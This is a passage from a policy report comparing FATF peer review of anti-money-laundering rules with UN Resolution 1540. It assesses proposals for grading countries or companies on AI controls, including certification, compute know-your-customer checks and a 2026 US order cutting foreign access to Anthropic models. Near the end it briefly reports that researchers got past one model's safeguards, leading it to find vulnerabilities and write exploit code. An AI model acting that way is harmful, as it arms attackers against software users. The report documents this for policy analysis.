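| Crime reduced | No measurable effect on other crimes within four years | No comparable data |

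The figures for laws passed favour the FATF, but they can't be compared directly. The FATF figure is a share of grades, which depend on whether a law is good enough, while the Resolution 1540 figure is growth in the number of measures that the 1540 Committee's experts could find. The timing of reforms is better evidence for the FATF's method, because countries improved mostly when reviewers were checking on them. Resolution 1540 has no compulsory review to produce a similar effect.

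The two systems cannot be fairly compared on whether officials apply the laws, because the 1540 Committee does not grade results. Researchers could learn something about this by posing as buyers of controlled equipment, much as Findley, Nielson and Sharman posed as buyers of shell companies. Premise 4, that practice follows law, seems right for many offshore centres but not for most of the countries the FATF has graded.

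Crime is even harder to compare. Money laundering happens every day, so a large improvement should eventually be visible in police and court records. Terrorists rarely use chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, so a decade without an attack could be due to good controls or luck. The same would be true of AI controls, whichever body ran them. A reviewer would have to judge a country by what its laboratories, DNA suppliers and police actually do, and practice is where countries get their lowest FATF grades.

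## When peer review grades duties set by the Security Council

The FATF already grades countries on one binding Security Council duty, freezing the assets of people and organisations the Council names. It doesn't grade most of what Resolution 1540 requires, such as export controls and the protection of dangerous materials. Comparing the graded duty with the ungraded ones is about as close as anyone can get to an experiment on what peer review adds to a mandate, although the duties also differ in other ways.

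### How an asset freeze becomes a grade

Recommendation 6, on terrorism, requires countries to freeze the assets of people and groups on the Council's lists, which include al-Qaeda and Islamic State. Countries also need a procedure for naming terrorists themselves, including at another country's request. Recommendation 7 covers people and companies that the Council has linked to the weapons programmes of North Korea and Iran. Both recommendations require a freeze "without delay", which the FATF defines as ideally within hours. Countries must also stop anyone from giving a listed person money or other assets, even indirectly.

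Suppose the Council lists a North Korean shipping company that has a bank account in a small country. The freeze has to take legal effect at once, without warning the company. Officials have to send the new name to banks, law firms and estate agents, and any firm that holds the company's assets has to freeze and report them. Supervisors have to check that firms do this and punish those that don't. The country also needs a way to release money that was frozen only because its owner has a similar name. The company can empty its account in an afternoon, so the country falls short of the standard if a minister must sign a separate order for each name and takes three weeks to do it.

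Assessors grade these laws and procedures for technical compliance. They grade the results for proliferation under Immediate Outcome 11, one of the 11 effectiveness outcomes. Dall and Keatinge's *Assessing the Global Response to Proliferation Financing* (2021) gives examples of what assessors look for, including whether banks know their duties, supervisors have issued guidance and the authorities have enough resources. The FATF's *Statement proliferation financing 2020* (2020) added a duty for governments and firms to assess the risk that someone will breach or evade the freezes.

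These criteria are much more specific than the "appropriate effective" laws that Resolution 1540 requires, but they cover less. The FATF's *Guidance counter proliferation financing* presents Resolution 1540 as one of the Council measures that FATF standards complement. But the FATF's *Guidance Proliferation Financing Risk Assessment Mitigation* limits Recommendation 7 to targeted financial sanctions and leaves out the resolution's other requirements. Resolution 1540 does not designate any people or organizations, so it gives banks no list of accounts to freeze. Even its ban on financing a non-state actor's weapons work falls outside Recommendation 7.

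### The Council tells states to follow the FATF

In Resolution 1617 of 2005, on al-Qaeda and the Taliban, the Council strongly urged all member states to implement the FATF's standards. It did so again in Resolution 2462 of 2019, on terrorist financing. In a 2013 resolution on North Korea, it welcomed the FATF's new Recommendation 7 and urged states to apply the FATF's detailed explanation of it.

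In Resolution 2462, the Council required states to make financing terrorism a serious crime but only urged them to follow the FATF's standards, so those standards remain soft law. The Council's support still helps the FATF, because finance ministers in non-member countries can tell their parliaments that the Council backs the standards. But it only partly answers the complaint that a small group writes rules for everyone, since the Council is even smaller.

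The FATF also has to adjust when the Council relaxes its rules. An asset freeze can stop an aid agency from working where a listed group controls territory, because payments for fuel or port fees may reach the group. In December 2022 the Council adopted Resolution 2664, which exempts payments needed for humanitarian aid and basic human needs from its asset freezes. For the sanctions on al-Qaeda and Islamic State, the exemption initially lasted two years, and the Council continued it in Resolution 2761 of 2024.

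In June 2026 the FATF wrote this exemption into Recommendation 6. That took three and a half years, although the FATF expects countries to apply a new freeze within hours. Media India Group's *FATF updates standards to protect humanitarian assistance* (2026) reports that countries must now implement both this exemption and the one for Afghanistan in Resolution 2615. Assessors can therefore criticize a country for a freezing law that is too broad as well as for one that is too weak. This may help the charities that lost bank accounts, though a bank can still decide that a customer who works in a war zone is too much trouble.

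### The same duty before and after grading

The Council ordered states to freeze assets linked to North Korea's weapons programmes in October 2006, and did the same for Iran that December. The FATF added Recommendation 7 only in 2012, and the first grades followed in 2014, so for about eight years no peer reviewer graded countries on this binding duty.

Dall and Keatinge studied all 118 evaluations published by October 2021 and found that, in every year from 2014, more countries started with one of the two lower grades than with one of the two higher ones. This suggests that the mandate alone was not enough.

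Countries reviewed later did not get steadily better first grades, and 2021 was arguably the worst year of all. Yet a country reviewed in 2021 had the same legal duty as one reviewed in 2015, and six more years to pass a law and read what assessors had criticised elsewhere. Countries that had already been reviewed did better, and 31 of the 118 jurisdictions later raised their grade on Recommendation 7. The number of non-compliant countries fell from 14 to six in the Asia-Pacific regional body and from ten to six in the eastern and southern African body.

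Countries mostly improved after their own review rather than while waiting for it, which is good evidence that peer review adds something to a mandate. Dall and Keatinge report the same pattern from their years of working with governments on the subject. Officials close to the sanctions process usually understood what the country had to do, but governments tended to act only after a report exposed their failings, unless senior politicians already took reviews seriously.

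The evidence has some weaknesses. Assessors may have become stricter as they learned the subject, which would hide progress among the countries reviewed later. Each year's reviews also covered different countries. Much of the improvement in Africa and Asia followed training and help with drafting laws, so the grades may have worked partly by showing donors which countries to help.

Practice was much worse than the law, as it is for money laundering. By October 2021, half of the 118 jurisdictions were compliant or largely compliant with Recommendation 7, but half were at the lowest level of effectiveness. Only the United Kingdom and the United States were at the highest. Some countries had probably improved since their visit, because 24 of the 31 that raised their legal grade had started with low effectiveness. The FATF did not grade effectiveness again, so these figures would not show any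 such improvement.

About 40% of jurisdictions had used the terrorism sanctions to freeze assets, according to a later FATF report cited by Rietbroek, writing for an association of sanctions specialists. In 70% of cases, businesses such as law firms and estate agents had a poor or unclear understanding of their duties on proliferation. The first figure is hard to interpret, because a country where no listed person keeps money has nothing to freeze. The second is a clearer sign of failure, because businesses that don't understand their duties are less likely to carry them out.

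### Terrorism and proliferation

Recommendations 6 and 7 require similar laws, but Recommendation 6 has more influence on whether a country is considered for the grey list because it is one of the six core Recommendations. Recommendation 7 counts only as one of the 40.

Countries did better on terrorism, where the stakes were higher, than on proliferation. In their first reviews, 34% had a lower grade on proliferation, and only 6% had a higher one. The difference can persist even as grades improve. According to the FATF's *4th Round Ratings* (2025), Albania rose from partially compliant to fully compliant on Recommendation 6 (terrorism) between 2018 and 2023, but only from non-compliant to partially compliant on Recommendation 7 (proliferation).

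The threat of listing may explain part of this gap, but countries have also had more time to work on terrorist financing, which FATF rules have covered since 2001, and politicians worry more about terrorists than about a front company buying machine parts. The gap was smaller for effectiveness, where 20% of countries did worse on proliferation than on terrorist financing and 11% did better. The FATF introduced both effectiveness grades at the same time and counts them equally towards listing, so the smaller gap fits either explanation. The terrorism grade also covers more, which may have lowered some countries' grades.

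### Freezing assets compared with controlling exports

The comparison with the duties in Resolution 1540 is less exact, mainly because the 1540 Committee's matrices record the measures a state has taken but do not grade them.

| | Freezing assets under Recommendation 7 | Controlling exports and securing materials under Resolution 1540 |
|---|---|---|
| Who checks | Peer assessors, in a compulsory review | The 1540 Committee's experts, mostly from documents |
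| Law | 50% of 118 jurisdictions compliant or largely compliant by 2021 | Recorded measures rose 7% in the five years to 2016, across all the resolution's duties |
| Practice | 18% at substantial or high effectiveness by 2021 | No grades |
| Main cost to the state | A law, a way to send out names, and supervisors | Licensing staff, technical experts, customs checks, and guards and locks for materials |
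| Who does most of the work | Banks and other private firms | Government agencies and the firms or laboratories that hold the materials |

The figures on law cannot show which duty states carry out better, because one is a level and the other a rate of growth.

Even with better data, asset freezing would have an advantage because it is cheaper. Banks already run software that checks customers against lists of names, and they pay for it themselves. A customs officer deciding whether a crate of pumps could serve a weapons programme needs technical knowledge or someone to call. A country with no nuclear material can ignore some of the rules on securing it, but one with a large port has to monitor goods in transit.

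Work against terrorist financing mostly involves financial and security officials. Dall and Keatinge found that work against proliferation financing can also involve trade ministries, customs, export agencies and nuclear regulators, many of which had never dealt with a FATF review. They suggest this wider range of agencies as one reason for the lower grades on proliferation. Export control depends on these agencies even more, so FATF-style grading would probably produce results more slowly there than it has for asset freezes.

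A fairer test would compare only financial rules. Resolution 1540's rules on financing weapons work and illicit exports, which peer reviewers don't grade, involve many of the same officials and banks as the asset freezes. If researchers scored a sample of countries and found their laws on such financing much weaker than their freezing laws, they could attribute more of the difference to peer review.

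The before-and-after evidence on Recommendation 7 is therefore stronger than this comparison. It supports the premise that a Council duty alone changes little, at least until someone examines each country. But it does so mostly for laws, and only for a duty that demands fairly little of states.

### When the Council divides

North Korea and Iran are the main targets of Recommendation 7, and the Council's permanent members have fallen out over both.

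A panel of experts used to investigate how North Korea evaded UN sanctions. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the panel's renewal, and it closed at the end of April. The sanctions stayed in force, so countries still had to freeze the same assets, and assessors could still grade countries on doing so. But governments no longer received the panel's public reports on which front companies, ships and banks to look out for.

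The loss came at a bad time for the FATF, because the current round of reviews requires countries to assess their exposure to proliferation financing. The FATF's *High-Risk Jurisdictions subject to a Call for Action* (2025) acknowledged that the end of the panel made reliable information harder to get, while North Korea's connections to the financial system were growing. The FATF said it would itself monitor how countries apply the sanctions. It can do some of this through its reviews, but assessors who spend two weeks in a country cannot replace full-time investigators. Eleven governments, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, set up their own monitoring team in October 2024. Its reports can fill part of the gap, but they lack the UN's authority, and a government friendly to North Korea can easily dismiss them.

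The dispute over Iran is harder for the FATF because it concerns whether the duty exists. Under the 2015 nuclear deal, any participant could bring back the old UN sanctions by notifying the Council that Iran had broken its commitments. HFW's *Re-imposition of UN sanctions on Iran* explains that the Council then had 30 days to pass a resolution keeping the sanctions lifted, or they would return automatically. A permanent member could therefore ensure their return by vetoing that resolution. France, Germany and the United Kingdom gave notice on 28 August 2025, according to Covington's *Reimposition of UN Mandated Sanctions Against Iran and Additional EU and UK Sanctions* (2025).

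The three European governments and the United States hold that the sanctions came back on 27 September. Russia and China say that the Europeans had no right to use the clause, and that the UN's remaining restrictions expired with the deal's resolution on 18 October.

The FATF sided with the Europeans. In its *Update Re application of UN Security Council Resolutions related to Iran*, published on 29 October 2025, it treated the old resolutions as back in force and therefore covered by Recommendation 7. It described the resulting edits to its standards as minor and said assessors were already grading countries on the Recommendation. Even before the sanctions returned, Iran's finance minister, Ehsan Khandouzi, had written to the FATF to protest the country's place in Recommendation 7, according to Iran Daily's *Iran calls for its removal from FATF recommendations*.

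Grading can keep pressure on a country even when the Council cannot agree. A government that would rather ignore the restored Iran sanctions now risks a lower grade, whatever Russia and China think. But China is a FATF member and was due for an assessment visit in 2026. If it does not apply the sanctions, assessors will have to decide how much to lower its grade for ignoring resolutions it considers no longer in force. They could treat this as one shortcoming among several, because Recommendation 7 also covers North Korea. China could dispute the grade at the plenary, where decisions need consensus. Russia has less influence there because its membership is suspended.

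Iran's case shows that grading has little effect on a government that rejects part of the rule. Iranian law exempts groups "attempting to end foreign occupation, colonialism and racism" from its ban on terrorist financing. In October 2026 the FATF credited Iran with limited progress on handling other countries' requests to freeze assets, according to *International cooperation* (2026), a summary by Finland's financial regulator, FIN-FSA. But the FATF found that Iran lacked an adequate system of targeted financial sanctions, ten years after its government first promised to fix its controls.

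### What each body gives the other

The Security Council imposes the legal duty that FATF reviews grade, and it supplies the list of names to which that duty applies. Both matter because a freeze takes away someone's use of their property without a trial. A bank might lose in court if it froze an account merely because a group of finance officials recommended it, whereas a government can point to a decision that binds it under the UN Charter.

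The FATF turns the Council's general order into specific criteria and checks whether each country meets them. It also makes the duty to freeze assets part of a review system that finance ministries already fear, so a country that neglects UN sanctions can move closer to a listing that affects its whole financial sector.

But the FATF cannot add names to the Council's lists. If the permanent members block new names, a country could freeze the assets of everyone listed and get a good legal grade while North Korea does business through a new, unlisted company. A mandate on AI that relied on the Council to keep a list current would have the same weakness, whereas assessors could keep grading countries on a standing duty through years of deadlock.

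## Proposals to rate countries on their AI controls

A rating system for AI controls must specify who sets the standard, whether states or companies are graded, who grades them, and the consequences of a bad grade. Since 2023, academics, think tanks and a former FATF official have proposed several such systems. Most of the proposals cite the FATF, but some would punish countries far more directly than the FATF does, and others would grade companies instead.

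### Certifying countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes the most detailed plan, in which an International AI Organization (IAIO) would certify countries rather than companies or individual models. It would cover all AI except what states build for military, intelligence and similar purposes.

The IAIO would write minimum standards together with companies and national regulators. Trager and colleagues outline it as an independent non-profit but do not insist on that form. They doubt that a UN agency would work, because the permanent members of the Security Council disagree more about AI than about aviation or nuclear power. Reserving board seats for the leading AI powers could keep them involved. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, does this for the ten states most advanced in nuclear technology.

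As an example of a standard, the IAIO could require every country to license:

- models trained with more than a set amount of computing, such as 10²⁴ operations;
- the companies that train models on that scale;
- data centres above a certain size, such as 1,000 specialised chips.

A company would have to describe its data, training methods and hardware to the national regulator before it built a model, and the company or a third party would then assess the model's risks. Data centres could not sell computing power to unlicensed companies, and they would have to report customers who trained powerful models or used them for high-risk purposes. The licences would cover much of the four AI controls, including testing, security and the screening of cloud customers, but not firms that make DNA to order.

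To certify a country, the IAIO would check that it had adopted the rules and could enforce them. Trager and colleagues expect this to include a test of results, like the FATF's 11 effectiveness grades. National regulators would inspect the companies themselves, so foreign officials would have fewer chances to learn trade secrets. A small country could ask the IAIO to monitor its companies, although the country would still have to impose any penalties. This improves on the FATF model, because FATF assessors can mark a country down for having too few supervisors but do not supervise its banks for it.

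Secrecy would still cause problems for whoever writes the standards. A good test for weapons risk may draw on the newest training methods or specific ways to misuse a model, and leading states will not want to share either. Trager and colleagues suggest that a state could recommend a standard without explaining why, but they accept that this would persuade fewer governments.

### Trade penalties

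A country that the IAIO refused to certify, for example because it had no law on testing models, would face two trade penalties. A company there that sold accounting software built on a locally trained model would lose its customers in every certified country, as would a company elsewhere that had built the same model into its own product. Certified countries would also stop exporting advanced chips and AI models to the uncertified country. Certification would not guarantee access to chips, however, so China could meet every standard and still not get the best American hardware.

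These penalties are closer to aviation rules than to grey-listing, which leaves banks and investors to decide how to react. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, audits how well each country oversees its airlines. The American regulator separately assesses whether a country meets ICAO standards, and can ban that country's airlines from operating in the United States if it falls short. An aircraft is much easier to turn away than software, and Trager and colleagues acknowledge that export control frameworks would have to develop further to deal with this.

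In a stronger version of the plan, a country could get its certificate only if its own law contained the trade bans. Governments usually prefer to let others punish rule-breakers. But under this version, a government that kept trading with an uncertified country would risk its own certificate, so it would take political effort to avoid enforcement rather than to start it. However, such an agreement is harder to launch, and if one or two large markets left, others might drop the bans too.

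The bans would also have to comply with trade law. World Trade Organization agreements allow restrictions that protect life, health or essential security. A panel judging whether a ban was necessary would consider how important its aim was, how much it contributed to that aim, how far it restricted trade, and whether a milder measure was reasonably available. Trager and colleagues think the bans would probably be allowed as long as they reduced the risk. But a government would struggle to show that a ban reduced the risk if anyone in the banned country could still offer the same model online.

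Trager and colleagues cite the rise in technical compliance under the FATF as a sign that their plan is feasible. Countries' effectiveness grades are much lower, so the FATF's record suggests that an IAIO would get laws passed but gives much less reason to expect that regulators would apply them.

### Looser versions

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), a broader survey co-written by three of the same researchers, describes an Advanced AI Governance Organization that would set standards and help countries adopt them. The organization could also monitor compliance. In the mildest version, countries would report on themselves, as they do under the Paris climate agreement. A stricter body would review countries as the FATF does, and the strictest would inspect large data centres. Ho and colleagues warn that agreement becomes harder as monitoring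 becomes more intrusive.

They also put more weight on rewards. A country might join to gain access to advanced AI or computing, as well as to avoid an import ban. They worry more than Trager and colleagues about speed, because international bodies write standards slowly and a leading model can be outdated and widely available within a year. This is a particular problem for weapons controls, since a standard that covered only the newest models would miss older ones that might already be dangerous.

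The G7's Hiroshima AI Process, launched in May 2023, might grow into something like the FATF. It produced principles and a code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. Shankar, in *The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is a Model for the G7*, points out that the FATF also began in the G7 and later brought in China, Singapore and Saudi Arabia. National AI safety institutes could take the role of financial intelligence units, which investigate suspicious transactions, and regional bodies could adapt the rules to local risks. But Shankar does not think that grey-listing would transfer easily. The G7 might limit access to advanced AI or cloud computing in countries that use AI dangerously, but its members would first have to align their own policies on AI and data protection. The proposal is mainly about how a small group could expand, and it does not specify which countries would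 assess which others.

The proposal closest to the FATF is *The Forum on AI Risk and Resilience (FAIRR)*, from the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American think tank. The forum would operate under the G20, without a treaty, and would include China. Members would agree on standards and review one another's national regulators. SCSP expects companies and investors to withdraw from countries that fail, and it cites Pakistan's experience on the grey list. However, the best estimates of the cost of FATF listing are modest, and SCSP does not explain why a business would leave a country because its AI laws were weak.

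Unlike the FATF, SCSP's forum would give votes to companies whose models exceed a computing threshold. States together would hold twice as many votes as companies. Each state would have at least one vote, and its share would grow with the number of qualifying companies based there. A country with several large developers would therefore gain influence through both its own votes and its companies' votes. The formula would strongly favor the United States, which may make countries with no qualifying companies reluctant to support the forum.

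Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024) collects lessons from existing institutions and does not propose a new body. Its chapter on finance, by the legal scholar Christina Parajon Skinner, covers the FATF and the Basel Committee, which sets standards for bank supervision. Neither is based on a treaty, so both can act more quickly than formal organisations. But unelected officials write their rules, which often become national law, and the public cannot easily find out who took part. Skinner expects more objections as standards become stricter. An AI body that began with voluntary principles might therefore meet little resistance until it tried to require expensive measures.

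Skinner also notes that the FATF has had more trouble securing compliance than the Basel Committee, partly because many more countries have money laundering than have large international banks. Only a few countries have companies that train the most capable AI models, so a small group could agree on how to test them, much as the Basel Committee did for banks. But almost any country could have a DNA supplier or a cloud provider, so rules for screening their customers would need membership as wide as the FATF's.

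### Finance or nuclear arms control as a model

In *The Pope and Anthropic agree* (Fortune), Wagman (2026) argues that finance is a better comparison for AI than nuclear weapons, which people who want international AI rules often cite. She has chaired the FATF's risk group and Israel's anti-money-laundering authority. Governments built nuclear weapons in identifiable facilities and other countries could verify their tests, whereas private companies develop AI and run it on commercial infrastructure all over the world. Like AI companies, banks compete across borders while sharing risks that no single company can contain. Wagman adds that the FATF got results without spending decades ratifying a treaty.

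Wagman's system would start with general commitments on risks that countries already agree about. It would then add criteria based on results, because rules about technical methods would be out of date within months. Panels of experts from government and industry would grade states and companies. Those that did well would gain market access and cooperation, and those that did badly would face increasing penalties. She thinks an understanding between the United States and China is essential but wants a wider coalition, such as the G20, to keep up the pressure. She does not say what the penalties would be or who would impose them.

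Wagman's experience gives some weight to her claim that the FATF changed behaviour "at scale", but she helped to run the system she is judging. The claim is more accurate for legislation than for practice.

The nuclear comparison still has supporters. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) likens the model testing done by national AI safety institutes to the IAEA's inspections, and predicts that the institutes will later test biological design tools. Trager and colleagues raise two objections to copying the IAEA. First, under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the IAEA verifies declarations only from states without nuclear weapons, whereas AI controls matter most in the leading powers. Second, the IAEA refers violations to the Security Council, which responds slowly and politically.

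Each comparison fits a different stage of AI. Training a leading model takes a large data centre full of scarce chips, which inspectors could look for much as they look for uranium enrichment plants. Ho and colleagues make a similar point. Once a model is on sale, the problem looks more like the one banks face, because cloud providers and DNA suppliers must find a few dangerous customers among many ordinary ones. Wagman's comparison is more useful for most of the four AI controls, because they concern this later stage or the ordinary work of police and regulators.

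An important flaw in the comparison with money laundering is that the world can tolerate much less failure in weapons controls. Authorities recover at most about 1% of criminal money, and the financial system still functions. A system that caught only 1% of attempts to order the DNA of a dangerous virus would be nearly worthless. Neither this comparison nor the one with uranium helps much with open-weight models, because anyone can copy a model, while uranium and money can each be in only one place at a time.

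### Grading companies instead

At the G7 summit in Evian in June 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed to governments that a US-led standards body work closely with other democracies. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) recommends accepting the offer, provided that governments and civil society take part and the standards are enforceable. It cites the FATF and the Basel Committee as precedents.

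The Brookings commentary mainly addresses how AI companies treat competitors and customers, such as whether they give other developers fair access to models and computing power. It proposes that auditors check the companies' conduct. The FATF is a poor precedent for this because it lists countries, and listing a country would do little to discipline one company that shut out its rivals. The commentary also overstates the penalty when it says that breaking FATF standards meant blacklisting in the financial markets, since most listed countries are only on the grey list.

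The Basel Committee is a better precedent, since national regulators apply its rules to individual banks. Central bank governors from the G10 group of rich countries set it up at the end of 1974, according to Skinner's chapter in the Microsoft volume. Brookings wrongly says that G7 leaders created it after the 2008 financial crisis. The Committee had more than three decades of experience when it adopted its third set of rules, Basel III, in 2010, so its history does not show that leaders can quickly create an effective standards body in response to a crisis.

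Several American proposals from 2026 also borrow from finance, but their model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that writes and enforces rules for American brokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. According to *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026), Thomas proposed an AI equivalent in April, Google published a version in June and Hassabis backed the idea in July. Days later, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar plan, which the White House chief of staff was reviewing.

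Under Thomas's design, every American company with a model trained on at least 10²⁶ operations would have to join the body. That threshold is a hundred times the one Trager and colleagues suggested three years earlier, so a fixed number in an international standard could quickly go out of date. The body's technical staff would draft rules, and separate enforcement staff would test models and audit companies. Independent members would outnumber industry members on its board. A government supervisor would approve the rules and could write its own if the body failed to act. A company that broke the rules could face extra testing, a fine or the suspension of its model.

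This would be much easier to enforce than a rating of countries, because American courts have power over American companies, but it would do less about models from abroad. Thomas would bar American cloud providers from offering foreign models that had not passed the body's checks, and would bar companies from deploying open-weight models that were not on a register of cleared models. Thomas concedes that a determined individual could still get a foreign model.

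Google proposes that, in the long term, each country test its own companies' models and recognise approvals given elsewhere. Countries would then need to be rated again, because the United States would have to decide whose tests to trust. A FINRA-style national body could therefore test companies while a FATF-style international body checks how well each country does its testing.

### Weapons misuse or AI safety in general

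| Proposal | Who sets the standard | Who is graded | Who grades | What failure costs | Chemical or biological misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trager and colleagues | IAIO, with companies and regulators | Countries | IAIO | Bans on AI imports and on exports of chips | One of many harms |
| Ho and colleagues | An intergovernmental or mixed body | Countries | The same body, if states agree | Possible loss of markets, AI or computing | Covered along with accidents |
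| Shankar | A wider Hiroshima Process | Not settled | Not settled | Possible limits on AI or cloud access | Not mentioned |
| SCSP | G20-based forum with company votes | National regulators | Other members | Lost business and investment | Part of its first aim |
| Wagman | A broad coalition, such as the G20 | Countries and companies | Public-private panels | Rising costs, less market access | Not mentioned |
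| Brookings | Companies, governments and civil society | Companies | Auditors | Unspecified enforcement | Not mentioned |
| Thomas | Industry body under a US supervisor | Companies | The body's staff | Extra tests, fines or suspension | Biological testing included |

SCSP puts misuse by terrorists and criminals first because governments already largely agree on it. Trager and colleagues note that the permanent members of the Security Council all want to stop small groups from threatening them, for instance with openly released models. Microsoft names AI-assisted chemical and biological weapons among the risks that call for international action.

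This is a good reason to begin with weapons and leave the rest of AI safety for later. A broad standard would also cover discrimination, jobs and political speech, on which governments agree much less. A country could score well on such a standard even if it had no rules for DNA suppliers. The FATF widened its remit only after it had members and a way of reviewing them.

### What governments have taken up

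Governments have adopted parts of these ideas. The Hiroshima Process now has a reporting framework for companies and other developers, not states. According to the OECD's *AI Risk & Accountability* page, organisations that develop advanced AI can report how they reduce risks, which makes their practices easier to compare. The framework does not include country visits to check regulators, which Shankar's comparison with the FATF might have suggested would happen.

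In February 2026 the OECD published an index of national AI capabilities and of progress in carrying out its AI Recommendation, a set of non-binding principles (OECD, 2026). The index combines existing indicators with new ones, and the OECD intends it for international comparison and future monitoring. It covers AI policy as a whole, so it is a poor guide to how well a country prevents weapons misuse. The American plan for a FINRA-style body has received high-level attention, but it would not rate countries.

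Unofficial assessments come closer to what a peer reviewer would look for. In November 2026, the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, published *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, which uses public information to assess 24 countries on 22 indicators. Most countries did fairly well at setting up institutions and worse at testing, verification and accountability. Fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. Chinese AI companies contributed to the report, and it includes a warning not to treat the results as a judgment or ranking. A grey list would require such a judgment, made by assessors more independent of the industry.

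*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) surveys the European Union and 19 other jurisdictions, none of them home to a frontier AI developer. It covers rules on assessing severe risks, testing models, prohibiting certain uses or capabilities, and reporting serious incidents. When the researchers confirmed that a jurisdiction had no rule, they recorded that. This makes their data more useful for grading than the 1540 Committee's matrices, in which a blank may just mean that the experts lack information.

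Sixteen of the 20 jurisdictions had provisions in at least three of these areas, but only 22% of the provisions were in binding law. Outside the EU, no jurisdiction legally required developers to have their models evaluated. Almost all the bodies that evaluate models lacked the power to act on their findings. Prohibitions were nearly four times as likely to concern how people use an AI system as what the system can do.

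An assessor could therefore expect to find more progress on banning harmful uses of AI than on testing models before release. Schwab and colleagues did not examine DNA suppliers, and their figures cover general-purpose AI rather than weapons alone. But a first round of reviews in these jurisdictions would probably produce many low grades for technical compliance on testing, even before assessors considered whether the tests were effective.

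## Whether the pressure would reach the states and people who matter

A government with a low grade on model testing has little reason to act unless someone penalizes it. The FATF can rely on banks to do that, or at least on governments' fear that they will. A body that graded AI controls would need something else that listed countries depend on and that suppliers might withhold.

### What gave banks their power

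Bank pressure rests on three conditions:

1. Nearly every country needs cross-border payments, to buy imports and to receive export earnings and money from relatives abroad.
2. A few financial centres supply them. A bank in Laos that wants to send dollars needs an account with a bank that can reach New York, and it has few alternatives if those banks refuse.
3. The firms that supply them run a risk of their own. Regulators can fine a bank that handles a criminal's money, so it may drop a customer from a listed country without an order from anyone.

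Governments have to do little to enforce the system because private firms act to limit their own risk. Nobody has to persuade the United States to punish Laos if a compliance officer in New York decides that a Laotian customer is not worth the risk. Where firms face no such risk, governments have to order the punishment themselves, and each will weigh it against its trade and diplomatic relations with the target country.

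Even when all three conditions are met, listing seems to cost most countries a modest amount of money. It is unlikely to have a larger effect where a supply meets only one or two of them.

### Chips and cloud computing

Chipmaking is highly concentrated. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and the restrictions extend to the machines that make them, including the most advanced ones from the Dutch company ASML. But withholding chips works poorly against a country whose controls get worse later. Egan and Heim (2023) point out in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* that a seller cannot take back exported chips or control their use. A country could stock up while its ratings were good, whereas a bank can close an account at any time.

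Engineers could in principle build chips that need permission to keep working. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, describes a design in which small security blocks on the chip count down a usage allowance. A supplier could then refuse to top up the allowance of a buyer in a listed country. Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip metering would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. By then chipmaking may be less concentrated, which would leave suppliers with much less power.

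The need for chips is also uneven. Losing access to them would hurt a country planning large data centres but would hardly affect one that rents its computing from abroad. A chipmaker runs no risk by selling to a country with weak rules on DNA orders, so it would keep selling until a government forbade it.

Cloud computing is a better fit because a provider can cut off a customer at any moment and already records each customer's chip time for billing. Most providers were in the United States when Egan and Heim wrote in 2023. Egan and Heim proposed that providers check who their customers are, as banks do, at least for those renting very large amounts of computing, and report suspicious ones to the government.

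That scheme would catch companies that train very large models. Someone who only wants to run a biological design tool needs far less computing and could stay well below the threshold. Ansari notes that a customer refused by one provider can also split the work among several providers or countries.

Cloud providers also don't fear fines the way banks do. A 2023 US executive order required them to verify the identity of foreign customers, but the Trump administration revoked it in January 2025. A provider that faces no penalty gains nothing by turning away a paying customer from a listed country.

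### Cutting off models by nationality

Access to the best closed models looks easy to withhold, because a handful of companies control it. The US government tried to withhold it in June 2026, though from all foreigners rather than from one country.

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which shared one underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos had fewer and went to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. On 12 June, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to stop giving any foreign national access to either model, inside or outside the United States. The order covered Anthropic's foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The next day, Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping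 US Order* (2026) reported that a US official had confirmed the department sent the letter.

The government was worried about cyberattacks rather than biological or chemical weapons. Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards, which led the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says every other model the company tested, including Kimi K2.7 from China, could write the same code.

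Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. R Street, an American think tank, notes that customers register with an email address, are not asked their nationality, and can easily disguise their location. An American could also have asked the model questions and forwarded the answers abroad.

The first legal challenge came on 23 June from Legion LegalTech, a Californian company that makes software for lawyers. *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that some of its developers are Canadians who work from Canada. The company argued that no statute gave the government the power to issue the order. It also invoked the doctrine that Congress must clearly authorise decisions of major importance, which was central to the Supreme Court's February ruling against President Trump's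 emergency tariffs.

It is unclear whether giving someone access to a model counts as an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that export rules cover the "release" of technology to a foreigner, and that the Commerce Department has treated cloud computing as a service outside those rules. Someone who types a question into Fable never sees its code or parameters. The government could argue that a foreign company might train a copy on the model's answers. But the rules on releases to foreigners inside the United States exclude finished software, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work out its source code.

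The department also cited a rule about military intelligence users in certain countries, including Russia and China, but applied its order to every foreigner. An order against one listed country might fit such a rule better, though a court would still have to decide whether access is an export.

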